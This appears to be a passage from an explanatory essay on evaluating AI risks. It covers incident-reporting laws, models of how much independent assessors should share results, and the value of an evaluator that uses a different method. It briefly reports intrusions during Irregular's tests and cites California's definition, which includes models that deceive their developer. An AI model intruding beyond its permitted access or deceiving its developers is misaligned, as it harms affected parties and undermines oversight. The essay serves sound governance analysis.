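Incident reports, user data and whistleblowers can reveal hazards that no benchmark covers. For example, the intrusion at Hugging Face led Anthropic to discover Irregular's fault. The main drawback is that this evidence often arrives only after someone has been harmed. Many cases also go unreported. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne told Bloomberg that there may be victims nobody knows about.

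Some incident reporting is now compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger. A similar New York law, due to take effect in 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

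These laws mainly cover severe harm. California's definition includes deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The intrusions during Irregular's tests seem to have injured nobody, so the law might not have required a report on them. Near misses like these are useful to other assessors because they reveal a fault before it causes serious harm. Reports to an official body don't automatically reach evaluators, and California's office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A wider duty to report near misses would supply more evidence, but officials would have to sort through more trivial cases, and published details could help attackers.

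The weakness of user data is that labs hold most of it. An outside evaluator with access to a sample of real conversations could look for harms that the lab's tests omit, but users' privacy would need strong protection. Whistleblowers can reveal what a lab knew and withheld, but they can't help with problems that nobody at the lab noticed.

### Letting assessors communicate less

If assessors repeat one another's mistakes, seeing less of one another's work might help. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this idea in papers from 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with doctors choosing between two drugs.

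1. The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than the old one.
2. The doctors start with different beliefs. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that he or she thinks is better.
3. The doctors then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with.
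4. If everyone gives up on the new drug, no further evidence about it arrives, and the mistake becomes permanent.

When all the doctors see all the results, one unlucky batch can turn the whole group against the new drug even if it is better. When they communicate in a ring, each doctor sees only two neighbours' results, so an unlucky batch misleads fewer doctors and the others keep testing the new drug. Doctors in a ring take longer to agree but are more often right. Zollman's 2010 paper gives the doctors a wider range of possible beliefs and reaches the same result. Its historical example is research on stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and the theory that bacteria cause ulcers recovered only in the 1980s. AI assessors could make a similar mistake if they all abandoned a type of test after poor early results and never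 tried it on later models.

Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with many other settings and found that less communication helps noticeably only on difficult problems, where there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are almost equally good. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

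AI risk assessment may meet some of these conditions, since few organisations do it and data on rare hazards are scarce. But if assessors took a hundred times as long to agree, they would still be deciding long after an AI system's release. Rosenstock and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows which real communities the model describes. They suggest keeping researchers who persist with unpopular theories, or demanding more data before anyone accepts a conclusion, both of which keep alternatives under consideration without hiding evidence.

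Zollman accepts in his later review that diversity matters mainly when a problem is hard, and that preserving it slows agreement and can leave a community permanently divided. In experiments, groups searching for the best solution to a problem sometimes did better when members saw less of one another's work, which gives the original idea some support. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* examines whether a period of diversity is what makes research efficient. AI safety funders could reserve part of their grants for unpopular methods while everyone continues to publish everything, though much of that money would go to methods that fail.

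### Paying for a sixth evaluator

Suppose a government already pays five evaluators who use the common tests and has money for one more. Two points from the decision researcher Jack Soll, in Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, apply to this choice. He says that going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from ten to 50, and that a crowd's accuracy depends on its members having different information and training.

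Let each of the five have an error variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.6 between any two of their errors. The government can hire a sixth evaluator just like them, or one who uses a different method. The different evaluator is less accurate, with an error variance of 2, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with each of the others'. If the government takes the plain average of all six estimates, the variance of that average is:

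with a sixth common-test evaluator: (6 + 30 × 0.6) / 36 = 0.667

with a different evaluator: (5 + 20 × 0.6 + 2 + 10 × 0.1 × √2) / 36 = 0.567

The variance with five evaluators was 0.680, so adding another that uses the common tests barely improves the estimate. Even an unlimited number of them couldn't reduce the variance below 0.6. The different evaluator would therefore be the better purchase here, even at several times the price, provided the budget could cover it.

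The result changes if the existing evaluators are less dependent than this:

| Correlation among common-test evaluators | Five evaluators | Sixth uses the common tests | Sixth uses a different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.373 |
| 0.6 | 0.680 | 0.667 | 0.567 |

The two choices are equally good when the correlation among the first five evaluators' errors is about 0.24. Below that, the government should hire the more accurate evaluator. If the correlation is 0.6, the less accurate evaluator with the new method is the better choice only if its errors have a correlation below about 0.35 with those of the first five. No one seems to have measured these correlations for AI evaluators, so a government would do well to test both kinds on questions with known answers before choosing.

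If the purpose is to catch hazards, the main drawback of adding a different method is false alarms. Suppose the evaluators assess 1,000 models, of which 50 have a serious hazard, and the tests they all use miss five of these. A sixth evaluator using the same tests would find none of the five. A different method that detects only 30% of hazards would find 1.5 of them on average, but if it also flagged 10% of the safe models, it would raise 95 false alarms to investigate. That is about 63 false alarms for each additional hazard found, so on these figures the method is worth using if missing a hazard is more than 63 times as bad as having to investigate a false alarm.
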